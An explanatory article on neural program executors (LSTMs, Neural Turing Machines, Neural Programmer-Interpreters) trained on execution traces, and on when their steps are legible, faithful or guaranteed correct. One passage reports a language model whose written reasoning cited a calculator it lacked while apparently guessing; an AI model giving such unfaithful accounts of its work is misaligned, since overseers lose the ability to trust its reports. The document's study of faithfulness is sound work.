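# Training neural program executors on recorded execution traces so that their steps can be checked

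## Background: neural networks that learn to run programs

A neural program executor is a neural network that carries out a procedure, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list, as a sequence of steps. Researchers train it on examples instead of programming the procedure into it. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until its results match the examples. They usually do this by gradient descent, which involves calculating how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeating this many thousands of times. Gradient descent only works if small changes in the weights cause small changes in the result, which explains some otherwise odd design choices in these systems.

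Anyone can check an ordinary addition program by reading its source code, but a trained network's weights are far harder to read. One way to make the network somewhat more readable is to train it on the recorded steps of an ordinary program, so that it produces comparable steps.

### Recurrent networks and the hidden state

Most early executors are recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. At step t, the network takes the current item x(t) and the hidden state h(t−1), a vector computed at the previous step, and computes a new hidden state h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1)). Its output at that step depends on h(t). The function f and its weights stay the same at every step, so the network can run for as many steps as the input requires, but the hidden state must contain any information it needs from earlier steps.

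Suppose a recurrent network is adding 47 + 38 and receives the digits in pairs from the right. The first pair, 7 and 8, sums to 15, so the network should output 5 and carry 1 to the next pair. A programmer would store that 1 in a variable called "carry", but the network stores it in its hidden state, perhaps spread over hundreds of unnamed numbers.

Plain recurrent networks struggle to learn to retain information over many steps. Training sends the error backwards through the steps and multiplies it by some factor at each one, so the error shrinks exponentially when the factors are below one and grows exponentially when they are above one. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) addressed this with a memory cell whose connection to itself has a weight of exactly 1, so the error passes back through it unchanged. The gates around the cell are learned units that multiply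 a signal by a number between 0 and 1. An input gate near 0 shields the stored value from new input, and an output gate near 0 keeps that value from disturbing the rest of the network. Later versions added a forget gate that can clear the cell. Networks of this design, known as LSTMs, learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, but their stored values are no easier to interpret than those of plain recurrent networks.

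In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM to read the text of a short Python program one character at a time and predict the number it prints. That number was the only training target. One of their programs sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. The characters had no built-in meaning for the network, so consistently replacing each one with a unique symbol would not have changed the task.

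On a separate task, adding two 9-digit numbers, the network reached 99% accuracy. This slightly overstates its ability, because Zaremba and Sutskever gave the network the correct earlier digits when scoring each digit (teacher forcing), so an early mistake could not cause errors in later digits.

Zaremba and Sutskever wrote that they did not know how far the network's method of addition was from the correct algorithm, and they listed simpler methods that would also score well. Adding digit by digit and ignoring carries gives the right answer whenever no carry occurs. Memorizing the sums of all two-digit numbers, and splitting longer numbers into two-digit pieces, would also do reasonably well. Some of the errors on the program task look like approximation. Where the right answer was 48369, the network with the best training schedule produced 48009, which is correct at both ends and wrong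 in the middle. A few such examples are not enough to show whether the network had learned the correct algorithm. Zaremba and Sutskever suggested that a large gap between the training data and the test data would make a better test, but left this for later work.

### Memory that a network can read and write

A hidden state has a fixed size, which makes it hard to run a procedure that has to store a long list. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, therefore attached an external memory to the network, a table of N cells that each hold a short vector of numbers. The network becomes a controller that, at every step, takes in input, reads from the table, writes to it and produces an output.

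In an ordinary computer a read names one address and returns what is there. That is no good for gradient descent, because switching from cell 2 to cell 3 is a jump, with nothing in between for a small adjustment to find. So the Neural Turing Machine reads every cell at once. The controller produces a weight w(i) for each cell i, with the weights between 0 and 1 and adding up to 1, and the read returns

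r = w(1)·M(1) + w(2)·M(2) + … + w(N)·M(N),

where M(i) is the content of cell i. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) calls this a soft read and defines it as a weighted average over the words in memory. If a weight changes slightly, so does the result, and training can proceed.

The drawback is that a read no longer has a single address. Suppose the memory has three cells, holding the numbers 7, 2 and 4, and the controller produces the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The read returns 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.2, which is not in any cell. If the correct procedure is to look in cell 1, it is unclear whether the machine followed it. An inspector could record "cell 1" because that cell has the largest weight, but the rest of the computation uses 5.2, not 7. The inspector can't work out the weights from the value either, since weights of 0.64, 0.36 and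 0 would also have returned 5.2.

Writing causes the same problem, and the effect persists. A write first erases each cell in proportion to its weight, then adds the new value in the same proportion. With the weights above and full-strength erasure, writing a 9 changes 7, 2 and 4 to 8.2, 4.1 and 4.5. All three cells have changed, but none holds a 9, and later reads use these mixed values.

How much the focus blurs depends on how the controller sets the weights over memory cells. It can set them by content, comparing a search key with every cell and favoring close matches, or by position, shifting the previous weights to neighboring cells. If the shift is slightly uncertain, say 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 over three positions, it spreads a sharp focus over three cells. To counter this, Graves and colleagues added a sharpening step that raises each weight to a power and rescales the results. For example,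 squaring and rescaling 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

With that help, trained machines can concentrate their weight on far fewer cells than in the three-cell example. On a copying task, Graves and colleagues found nearly all the weight on a single cell at each step. From plots of the reads and writes, they could reconstruct the method as a few lines of pseudocode: write each item to the next cell, go back to the start, and read the cells out in order. The machine had trained only on sequences of up to 20 items, and it copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. At 120 items, it duplicated one item and pushed everything after it back one place. The pseudocode does not include this error. The researchers wrote it afterwards as a summary of the runs they had looked at, and it described those runs well, but nothing in the network forced it to follow the same steps on other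 inputs.

Two years later, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) presented a successor, the differentiable neural computer, in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. It keeps the soft reads and writes, and adds a record of which cells are in use and a table of links that tracks the order in which the machine wrote to them. After training on random graphs, it answered questions about a map of the London Underground. Given a starting station and a list of lines to follow for seven steps, it named the right destination 98.8% of the time. It found a shortest path of four steps 55.3% of the time.

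In *Differentiable neural computers*, a plain-language account of the work, Wayne and Graves (2016) reported that they could partly analyze the machine's use of memory by plotting which cells it read for which answers. In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, however, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) examined the machine's internal activity and found that searching by content gave noisy, flat weights. Following the links from one cell to the next was worse, because the blur in the weights grew exponentially with each hop.

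They also had trouble checking how the original machine worked. They suspected that it solved short versions of a repeated-copying task by using a different search key for each repetition, a trick that would not work on longer versions. They could not easily prove this, because a human reader could make little sense of the keys or the vectors the machine wrote.

### Execution traces and two ways to train

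The alternative is to specify the steps before training. An execution trace is the recorded sequence of steps that a program takes on one input, with what it saw and did at each step. Here is a program of four lines that adds up the numbers in a list:

```
total = 0
for d in [4, 7]:
    total = total + d
print(total)
```

And here is its trace, with the values of the variables after each step:

| Step | Line | d | total |
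|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 2 (list exhausted) | 7 | 11 |
| 7 | 4 (prints 11) | 7 | 11 |

The four lines of code here produce seven steps, and a list of three numbers would produce nine. The trace records only one of the program's possible runs, on one input. Such a trace is easy to record because Python has a built-in hook that reports each line as the program reaches it, along with the current variables. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) uses that hook to collect training data and defines execution traces similarly, as records of variable states and of the movement from line to line.

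*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) describes each entry in a neural executor's trace as a pair of step input and step output. The step input is what the controller receives, which consists of an observation of its environment (the scratch pad or array it works on), the program it is currently running and that program's arguments. The step output is what the controller should emit, which consists of the next program to call, the arguments for it and whether to stop. The pairs usually come from an ordinary program, the reference program, whose steps count as correct. They do not include the hidden state because the reference program does not have one.

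An executor can be trained in two ways. Input–output supervision uses pairs of inputs and correct final outputs. For the list above, the network is trained to output 11 when given [4, 7], with no constraint on the steps in between. *Learning to Execute*, the Neural Turing Machine's copying task and the Underground questions all used this kind of supervision. Trace supervision trains the network to reproduce each step of a recorded trace, so a wrong move at step 3 counts as an error at that step, even if the final answer is right. Reed and de Freitas (2015), who trained the best-known executor of this type, described the choice in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* as one between a huge number of weak labels and a small number of rich ones.

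Input–output supervision leaves a network's method undetermined in two ways. First, a finite set of examples doesn't determine the function. Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81) and asks for the value at 10. Bob answers 100, but Alice still can't be sure that he is squaring. The formula x² + (x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 9) fits her three pairs but gives 135 at 10, so Bob's answer rules it out. Multiplying the second term by (x − 10) produces a formula that fits all four pairs. However many questions Alice asks, some other formula fits all the answers. Bob could state his rule for Alice to check directly, but a network trained on inputs and outputs can't.

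The second way is easier to overlook. Even if the network gets every answer right, the answers do not determine which steps it took. Bubble sort and merge sort return the same list using different steps, so a perfect score does not help an inspector confirm that the network is doing bubble sort.

Trace supervision addresses both problems on the inputs that the traces cover, and it is still in use. The executors from 2014 to 2016 were small research systems. One of the Neural Turing Machines that learned to copy had 17,162 adjustable weights. Researchers still study recurrent designs of this general sort, as in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), but most training on traces now uses transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. For example, Beck and colleagues describe Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights and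 was trained on Python traces from more than 120 million functions.

Whether people can rely on an executor trained this way depends on three things. The first is whether anyone can audit its steps. Reading them is not enough, because the network could emit all the right steps while doing some of the computation in its hidden state. The second is how much effort the labels take, since someone needs a working reference program before there are any traces to train on. The third is whether the steps stay correct on inputs unlike those in the recorded traces, such as a much longer list.

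## How a Neural Programmer-Interpreter learns from traces

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), an executor built by Reed and de Freitas at Google DeepMind, made trace supervision widely known. Their paper won one of two Best Paper Awards at the ICLR conference (ICLR, 2016). De Freitas was also a professor at Oxford, and the computer science department's notice about the award, *ICLR Deep Learning Conference*, presented listings of the network's steps as a way for people to follow what the machine was doing. These listings are traces, though the notice calls them code, and each covers one run on one input. The programs that produce them are vectors of numbers, which are no easier to read than any other weights.

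An NPI carries out a procedure by calling programs, much as ordinary software calls functions. To add two numbers, it runs ADD, which calls ADD1 to add a single column and LSHIFT to move one column to the left. ADD1 calls CARRY when there is a 1 to carry. The lowest-level program, ACT, is the only one that changes anything outside the network, for example by moving a pointer or writing a digit. Each program is a learned vector, called its embedding. The core, a single LSTM with two layers of 256 units, runs all the programs with the same weights. It behaves differently for each program because it receives a different embedding.

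### From an observation to the next call

For addition, the environment is a scratch pad with four rows: the first number, the second number, the carries and the output. Each row has its own pointer. The controller never receives the whole pad. At each step it gets the digits under the four pointers, along with the arguments of the current program, which are three integers. A small network called the encoder turns these into a vector of fixed length:

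s(t) = f_enc(e(t), a(t)),

where e(t) is the observation and a(t) the arguments. Other tasks need other encoders, since an observation might be an image. As long as every encoder produces a vector of the same length, one core can work with all of them.

The core combines this vector with the embedding p(t) of the current program and with its own previous hidden state:

h(t) = f_lstm(s(t), p(t), h(t−1)).

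Three decoders then compute the step's outputs from h(t). The first gives r(t) = f_end(h(t)), the probability that the current program should finish. The second gives a key, k(t) = f_prog(h(t)), which identifies the next program to call. The third gives the arguments for that call, a(t+1) = f_arg(h(t)).

To turn the key into a program, the NPI uses a table with one row per program. Each row holds a short key and a longer embedding. The key only has to identify the program, while the embedding has to contain enough information to steer the core through a whole sequence of actions. The NPI multiplies k(t) with each stored key, entry by entry, adds up the products and takes the row with the largest total:

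i* = the row i with the largest M_key(i) · k(t), and p(t+1) = M_prog(i*).

Suppose the stored keys are (1, 0) for ADD1 and (0, 1) for LSHIFT, and the core produces (0.9, 0.2). The dot products with the two keys are 0.9 and 0.2, so the next program is ADD1. The NPI then retrieves only the stored embedding of ADD1, whereas a Neural Turing Machine would have returned a blend of the two embeddings. An inspector can therefore accurately record ADD1 as the program the network ran next.

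The last equation describes the environment:

e(t+1) ~ f_env(e(t), p(t), a(t)).

The next observation depends on the current one, the program and its arguments. The "~" allows for environments with some randomness. On the scratch pad, an instruction to write a 2 puts a 2 under the pointer.

### The call stack

Programs that call other programs need a way to return. Ordinary software uses a stack, a pile of records in which the most recent one comes off first, and so does the NPI. A run goes as follows:

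1. A call begins with the program's embedding, its arguments and a hidden state of all zeros.
2. The encoder and core run for one step and produce the stop probability, the key and the next arguments.
3. If the current program is ACT, the environment changes as the arguments specify. ACT calls nothing further.
4. If it is any other program, the NPI looks up the next program, puts the caller's embedding and hidden state on the stack, and starts the new call at step 1.
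5. When that call finishes, the NPI takes the caller's embedding and hidden state back off the stack. If the caller's stop probability had reached 0.5, the caller finishes too. Otherwise it continues from step 2 with a fresh observation.

Because the stop probability comes out together with the next call, a program can make one last call and then finish.

Because step 1 sets the hidden state to zeros, CARRY starts from the same hidden state in the first column of a sum as in the thousandth, so its hidden state can't bring anything over from earlier columns. But the NPI restores the caller's hidden state when the subprogram ends, as Kant describes, so ADD keeps one running hidden state across all the columns of a long sum. In principle the stack also lets a program call itself, but *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* was the first work to train an NPI to do that.

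Within a call, the controller often needs its hidden state. For example, LSHIFT has to move four pointers to the left, one after another. The digits under the pointers do not reliably show which pointers have already moved, since two neighboring digits may be the same. Reed and de Freitas note more generally that the current observation often contains too little information to choose the next action, and they rely on the LSTM to retain what it needs from earlier steps.

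### Adding 96 and 125

Reed and de Freitas print the trace that a trained NPI generated for 96 + 125. All four pointers start in the rightmost column, so the controller receives a 6 and a 5. It then makes eleven calls to deal with that column:

| Step | Program running | Call it makes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADD | ADD1 | Nothing yet |
| 2 | ADD1 | WRITE OUT 1 | A 1 appears in the ones column of the output row |
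| 3 | ADD1 | CARRY | Nothing yet |
| 4 | CARRY | PTR CARRY LEFT | The carry pointer moves to the tens column |
| 5 | CARRY | WRITE CARRY 1 | A 1 appears in the tens column of the carry row |
| 6 | CARRY | PTR CARRY RIGHT | The carry pointer goes back to the ones column |
| 7 | ADD | LSHIFT | Nothing yet |
| 8 | LSHIFT | PTR INP1 LEFT | The pointer on 96 moves to the 9 |
| 9 | LSHIFT | PTR INP2 LEFT | The pointer on 125 moves to the 2 |
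| 10 | LSHIFT | PTR CARRY LEFT | The carry pointer moves to the carried 1 |
| 11 | LSHIFT | PTR OUT LEFT | The output pointer moves to the tens column |

In the tens column, 9, 2 and the carried 1 add up to 12. ADD1 writes a 2 and calls CARRY, which puts a 1 in the hundreds column of the carry row. LSHIFT then moves all four pointers again, so this column also takes eleven calls.

In the hundreds column, 96 has no digit, 125 has a 1, and the carry row has another 1, so ADD1 writes a 2. The column needs only seven calls because there is nothing to carry. The output row now holds 221, and the last LSHIFT leaves the pointers on a column with no digits, which is where the program should stop. The whole run takes 29 calls after the initial call to ADD, 21 of them to ACT.

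Reed and de Freitas relabeled those 21 calls for readability. The network emits ACT with coded arguments. Another of their examples, which adds the last digits of 934 and 348, shows these arguments in a less edited form. ACT (4, 2, WRITE) writes a 2 in row four, the output row. ACT (3, LEFT) moves the carry pointer left, and ACT (3, 1, WRITE) writes the carried 1.

The NPI writes the carry on the pad at step 5, and the carry pointer is on it again when the NPI adds the tens. An inspector can therefore find the carry, unlike in the recurrent network that added 47 and 38.

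The trace still leaves out some of the work, because the NPI never records that 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. It reads the digits under the pointers, writes a 2, and then calls CARRY, so the core has to learn single-digit addition from examples. The omission is small here because there are only 200 cases to check (ten values for each of two digits, with or without a carry). A program with larger steps could leave much more of its work out of the trace.

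### Training on the traces

Each training example pairs a step's input with its correct output. For step 2 above, the input is the digits 6 and 5 with ADD1 running, and the correct output is a call to ACT with arguments that write a 1 in the output row.

Training adjusts the weights, including the program embeddings, to make the correct outputs as probable as possible. Reed and de Freitas maximize the log-likelihood of the traces, which is a sum over steps:

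log P(trace outputs | trace inputs) = Σ log P(output at step t | inputs at steps 1 to t).

Each term of the sum has three parts:

log P(next program | h(t)) + log P(next arguments | h(t)) + log P(stop or continue | h(t)).

If the network gives the correct program a probability of 0.9, the correct arguments 0.8 and the correct stop decision 0.99, that step contributes −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.01 = −0.34 to the log-likelihood. A perfect step would contribute 0. The arguments account for most of the shortfall, so gradient descent can raise the total most by improving their prediction. Training on the final answer alone would not show which decision was at fault.

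During training, Reed and de Freitas supply the correct next program at every step, regardless of which one the network would have picked. This lets the NPI use a lookup that selects only the best-matching row, even though gradients can't pass through that selection. Because each choice has a label, training can raise the probability of the correct program directly, without sending any error back through the lookup.

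Training on traces has a drawback similar to that of the teacher forcing Zaremba and Sutskever used for scoring. In training, a mistake at step 3 has no effect on step 4, because the trace supplies the correct input for step 4. When the trained network runs by itself, its mistakes affect later steps. A wrong pointer move may lead to an observation that occurs in no correct trace, and the network has had no practice in recovering from it.

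Because the hidden state resets to zeros at every call, each call can also serve as a separate, short training example. This greatly shortens the training sequences for bubble sort, which sweeps through an array repeatedly, comparing neighbors and swapping those in the wrong order. Going by the pattern of the traces in the paper, an array of 20 numbers takes 20 sweeps of 19 comparisons each, and more than 1,500 low-level actions in total. A network without subprograms would have to learn all of these as one sequence, storing its state at every step. In the NPI, the top-level program makes only about 40 calls, and each sweep makes about 20. Reed and de Freitas give this as the reason they could train on much longer arrays. They did not test the version without subprograms, because its traces would quickly have become too long to hold in memory.

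The order of the examples also mattered. At first, Reed and de Freitas trained the network on the simplest subprograms, such as moving a pointer, before harder ones, such as comparing and swapping two numbers. They acknowledged that knowing which subprograms are difficult is itself a form of supervision. In the conference version of the paper, they instead measured the average prediction error on each program every 1,000 training steps, then sampled examples more often from the programs with larger errors. They set the sampling rates with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. A temperature setting controls how strongly the softmax favors the programs with larger errors. With two programs at errors of 0.1 and 0.5 and a temperature of 0.2, about 88% of the examples would come from the second program. This adaptive curriculum immediately did much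 better than the best order they had designed by hand.

Later models with different architectures are also trained on recorded steps. *CWM* (2025) describes training the Code World Model, a large language model, on data that record the state of the Python interpreter at events such as executed lines, return statements and exceptions. Silva (2026), in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, trains a small executor for simple register instructions on complete traces, and also supervises which arithmetic operation it selects at each step.

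### Sorting

Reed and de Freitas chose bubble sort to test whether the network could learn a particular sorting algorithm, not just whether it could sort. Their printed trace for the array [9, 2, 5] suggests that it could. The first sweep swaps 9 with 2 and then 9 with 5, which leaves the array in order. The NPI still makes two more sweeps, comparing every pair again and swapping nothing. It could have sorted the array with fewer sweeps, but the reference program makes one sweep per element, and the network does the same.

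The sorting environment has two pointers for the numbers being compared and a third that counts sweeps. It also supplies a bit that indicates whether a pointer is at the start or end of the array. For the main experiment, Reed and de Freitas generated 64 traces for each array length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in all, using single-digit numbers. For comparison, they trained a sequence-to-sequence LSTM, a standard design that reads the whole input before producing the output, with the same number of layers and hidden units as the NPI's core.

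The sequence-to-sequence network failed on arrays longer than 25 elements, while the NPI sorted arrays of up to about 60, three times the longest in its training data. On longer arrays, its pointer sweeps took the wrong number of steps. Reed and de Freitas interpret this as a problem with counting.

This bubble sort failure is strange because the environment signals when a pointer reaches the end, so a controller that relied only on that signal would not need to count. The network had presumably learned to depend on something else as well, perhaps a part of its hidden state that tracked the length of a sweep and worked well enough for lengths up to 60. The trace showed what went wrong, which Zaremba and Sutskever could not determine for their network's wrong answers, but it didn't show why the controller ended a sweep in the wrong place.

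In a second experiment, Reed and de Freitas fixed the length at 20 and varied the number of training examples. The NPI began to learn with 2 examples and sorted almost perfectly with 8. The sequence-to-sequence network needed 64 examples to begin learning and more than 250 to sort well.

These figures somewhat overstate the NPI's advantage. One trace of a 20-number sort contains 380 calls to the subprogram that compares two neighbors, so 8 traces contain 3,040 of them, each with its correct steps. Reed and de Freitas note that the NPI can extract subprogram traces from each sorting example. The sequence-to-sequence network also had no scratch pad, pointers or subprograms, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the traces. It does show that someone who already has a reference program needs to run it only a few times to get enough training data.

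### Long addition

The addition experiments, which Reed and de Freitas included at reviewers' request, separate these factors a little better. They trained an NPI on 32 examples for problem lengths from 1 to 20 digits. It then got every sum right at every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits.

Reed and de Freitas compared the NPI with three sequence-to-sequence networks, all trained without traces. The first received each problem as a line of text, with 90 + 160 = 250 written as "90X160X250". It could reliably predict one or two digits but could not manage 20-digit sums. The second received the two numbers stacked, with their digits reversed so that the ones came first, and wrote its answer after reading them. It had 16 times as many examples as the NPI, according to lecture slides on Reed and de Freitas, but barely got past 5 digits.

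The third network also received the digits stacked and reversed, but it produced each answer digit as soon as it read the corresponding pair. Trained on twice as many examples as the NPI, it generalized to sums of just over 2,000 digits.

That result suggests that the traces only partly explain the NPI's success. A plain LSTM trained only on inputs and outputs reached most of the NPI's 3,000-digit length once its digits were in a convenient order. Reed and de Freitas concluded that locality makes a large difference. Addition is easy to extend to longer numbers when each step depends only on a few nearby digits. The NPI learns from its traces to move its pointers so that this is always the case, whereas the third network's input already had the digits arranged this way.

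The NPI's steps are much easier to check than the LSTM's. The LSTM must hold its carry in the hidden state for all 2,000 digits, so an inspector who finds a wrong digit can't easily tell whether the network lost the carry or added the column incorrectly. With the NPI, the inspector can look in the carry row.

The addition result has held up in a second implementation. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* reimplemented the NPI because no public version existed. Trained on 200 traces of sums with at most three digits, the new version added correctly at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits. It needed one change, an eleventh encoder symbol to mark the end of the input. The paper reports that with the original ten symbols, one for each digit, the program did not stop properly.

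### Pictures of cars, and several tasks at once

In the original paper's third task, the NPI receives a rendered image of a car and has to move the camera, 15 degrees at a time, until the image shows the car from a target angle and elevation. A program called GOTO first calls HGOTO to correct the horizontal angle, then VGOTO to correct the elevation. These call subprograms for left, right, up and down, which call ACT. In one example, the NPI moves the camera left twice and then down once.

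The scratch pad contains only the target pose, so the model has to work out the current pose from the image. It does this with a convolutional network (a type designed for images) that Reed and de Freitas trained from scratch along with the rest of the model. The training runs started at horizontal angles between −75 and 75 degrees and elevations between 0 and 60 degrees, and all ended with the car facing the camera at an elevation of 15 degrees.

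Reed and de Freitas admit that one could train a network to recognize the pose and then compute the shortest path by ordinary means, but they wanted to show that the same core could handle images as well as digits. The steps are harder to check here because "move left" is correct only if the car is to one side of the target angle, and the trace does not record what angle the network inferred from the pixels.

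To see whether one network could learn everything, they trained a single NPI on all three tasks, 21 programs in total, and compared it with an NPI trained separately on each. The sums had 10 digits, the arrays had 5 numbers, and the camera needed up to four moves. These are the percentages of test runs that the networks got right, with the last column showing the result after Reed and de Freitas added a program for finding the largest number in an array:

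| Task | One network per task | One network for all | After adding MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Sorting | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Camera, cars from training | 89.5 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Camera, new cars | 88.7 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Maximum | – | – | 100.0 |

Sharing a network did not reduce accuracy on sorting and slightly improved it on the camera task. Accuracy was only a little lower on new cars than on familiar ones. Addition fell from 100% to 97%, a drop that matters for long inputs. If errors occur independently in each column, 97% on ten digits corresponds to 99.7% per column. At that rate, only about one 3,000-digit sum in 10,000 would be correct. Reed and de Freitas do not report how the shared network performed on longer sums.

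### Adding a program without retraining the core

The system is called a "programmer" because it can learn new programs after its original training. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, because the same weights are used for both. The NPI can avoid this because a new program only needs a new row in the program table.

Reed and de Freitas tested this with MAX, which finds the largest number in an array. MAX calls BUBBLESORT and then RJMP, a second new program that moves the pointers to the right-hand end, where sorting has put the largest number. They trained only the randomly initialized embeddings of these two programs on example traces and froze every other weight in the shared network. The NPI learned MAX perfectly, and its scores on the other tasks did not change.

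Freezing the core does not quite guarantee that result. The NPI selects the program whose stored key matches best, so a new program's key could match better than the correct one, and ADD might start calling RJMP by mistake. Reed and de Freitas describe two precautions. One is to include traces of the existing programs when training the new ones. The other is to forbid existing programs from calling any added after them, which removes the risk without requiring the old training data.

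MAX is an easy test because nearly all of its work is a sort that the network could already do. Still, an inspector who had checked BUBBLESORT before MAX was added would not have to start over, because with the second precaution in place, BUBBLESORT's embedding, the core and the set of programs it can call stay unchanged.

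## What it means for a step to be checkable

Each line in the NPI's listing for 96 + 125 names one action, such as moving a pointer or writing a digit. An inspector can read the line and compare it with what an addition program should do. Whether that is reason enough to trust the executor depends on four properties that are easy to confuse:

- A step is legible if a person can read it and tell what it does.
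- It agrees with the reference program if that program would do the same thing at that point.
- It is faithful if it is part of what produces the answer, as opposed to a report that accompanies the answer.
- It is guaranteed if the executor will get it right on every valid input, including inputs that nobody has tried.

### How the properties come apart

A step can be easy to read and still be wrong. When the NPI sorted a long array incorrectly, each wrong pointer move was as easy to read as a correct one.

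A step can also agree with the reference without being faithful. Suppose a network is trained to produce two outputs, one listing the digits and carries of schoolbook addition and the other giving the sum. The list might match the reference at every step even though the network computes the sum another way. Networks do learn other ways to add. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that adds 6 and 8 by finding the remainders of the sum on division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, all in parallel. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as positions on a helix and add by manipulating those positions.

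Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish how convincing an explanation is to people from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Their example is a component trained on sample explanations to write justifications for a model's decisions. This training makes the text convincing but does nothing to make it faithful. They also advise against measuring faithfulness with human-provided correct answers, because such answers reflect what the model should do. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar warning from Camburu, who distinguishes a faithful explanation from a correct argument for the answer. A recorded trace is a correct answer of this kind, so high agreement with it shows that training worked but doesn't establish that the steps are faithful.

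In work published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers found both faithful and unfaithful steps in the written reasoning of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced its answer for the square root of 0.64 to an internal computation of the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, the written reasoning mentioned a calculator, which the model did not have, and their analysis suggested that the model was guessing.

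The case for faithfulness is stronger for the NPI because only its actions change the scratch pad. A digit written in the output row is faithful by construction, since that row is the answer. A 1 written in the carry row is faithful only if the controller later uses it, which an inspector could test by changing the 1 and seeing whether the next digit changes. This test would not explain why the controller wrote the 1.

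Faithful steps may still not be guaranteed correct. The NPI's swaps do sort the array, but the sorting fails on long arrays. According to *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, a guarantee requires that the network's next step output match the correct program's for every sequence of step inputs that can occur within one call on a valid problem. Correct runs establish this only if together they cover all of those sequences.

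### From correct steps to a correct result

The basic argument for checking steps is an induction. Let s(t) be the state of the environment and the call stack after t steps of the executor's run, and let a(t) be the executor's next step output. Let s\*(t) and a\*(t) be the same things for the reference program, and let U be the rule that turns a state and a step output into the next state. The argument has three premises:

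1. The runs start in the same state: s(0) = s\*(0).
2. Every step output matches: a(t) = a\*(t) for every t.
3. The environment and the stack follow the rule: s(t+1) = U(s(t), a(t)).

If the two states are equal after t steps, then

s(t+1) = U(s(t), a(t)) = U(s\*(t), a\*(t)) = s\*(t+1),

so they are also equal after t + 1 steps. They are equal at the start, so they stay equal throughout. The decision to stop is part of the step output, which means that both runs end at the same step and in the same state. If the reference program's result is correct, so is the executor's.

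The hidden state affects the environment only through the step outputs, so an inspector who has checked every step of a finished run can ignore the hidden state for that run. It still matters for the next run, because it helps determine what the controller will do.

The induction also requires every step to match, so a high average match rate is not enough. The NPI needs roughly 1,500 actions to sort 20 numbers. If 99.9% of actions matched the trace and errors were independent, only about 22% of runs of that length would contain no wrong step.

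### What the argument takes for granted

The starting state has to be valid as well as identical. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain it. When searching for 9 in the unsorted array [9, 2, 5], it compares 9 with 2, discards the left half, compares 9 with 5 and wrongly reports that 9 is absent, even though every step matches the reference program's. In *Certifying Algorithms*, a survey of programs that supply evidence for their answers, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out that binary search doesn't detect when an array is unsorted, and that always detecting this would generally require going through the whole array.

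The inspector also needs a complete and accurate log. Ordinary code outside the network should record each step output as it is sent to the environment, because a log that the network writes separately could differ from the steps it took. The log must also include the original input. If an executor overwrote [9, 2, 5] with [1, 2, 3], the array would be sorted, and nobody could tell from it alone that the numbers were wrong. McConnell and colleagues recommend keeping a private copy of the input that the program can't alter, or monitoring every change to the input. With soft reads, a complete log would have to include the weight on every cell.

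The reference program has to be correct, and matching its steps does not show that it is. McConnell and colleagues consider using the full record of a program's computation as evidence for its answer. Checking that the record follows the program is easy, but proving that the record makes the answer correct amounts to proving the program correct. They show that the record, the program's text and a formal proof that the program is correct together count as valid evidence.

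Using a well-known method does not remove the need for such a proof. In 1991 the developers of the algorithm library LEDA added a program that decides whether a network of points and lines can be drawn without any lines crossing. The method was known to be correct, and they had tested the program on a few networks. In 1993 a researcher sent them a crossing-free drawing of a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw that way. They took some days to find the bug. An executor trained on traces from that program could have matched it at every step and given the same wrong answer.

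The environment must carry out each step correctly. This is easy to ensure for a scratch pad, where a few lines of ordinary code can move a pointer or write a digit. Larger operations are riskier. For example, one version of the Pentium processor had an incomplete lookup table in its division hardware, so a program could divide the right numbers and still get the wrong result. If the environment is partly random, the log must also record what happened after each action, so that the inspector can give the reference program the same observations.

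Finally, exact comparison requires discrete steps. "Write a 2" either matches or does not, but two real numbers may differ slightly. An inspector could accept differences of up to 0.001, but over 1,000 steps these could add up to 1, and the induction would no longer hold. Silva's executor rounds the numbers it stores, so Silva also compares it with a reference that rounds in the same way.

### Checking a run and testing beforehand

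Checking a run means looking for mistakes in the steps an executor actually takes, whereas testing it before use tries to predict whether it will make mistakes. That prediction can miss rare cases. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes an earlier one-layer transformer that got about 99% of five-digit sums right. It could pass a carry across two digits but not three or more, so it failed on 77778 + 22222, where a carry runs through the whole number. At that error rate, a test of 100 random sums has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes.

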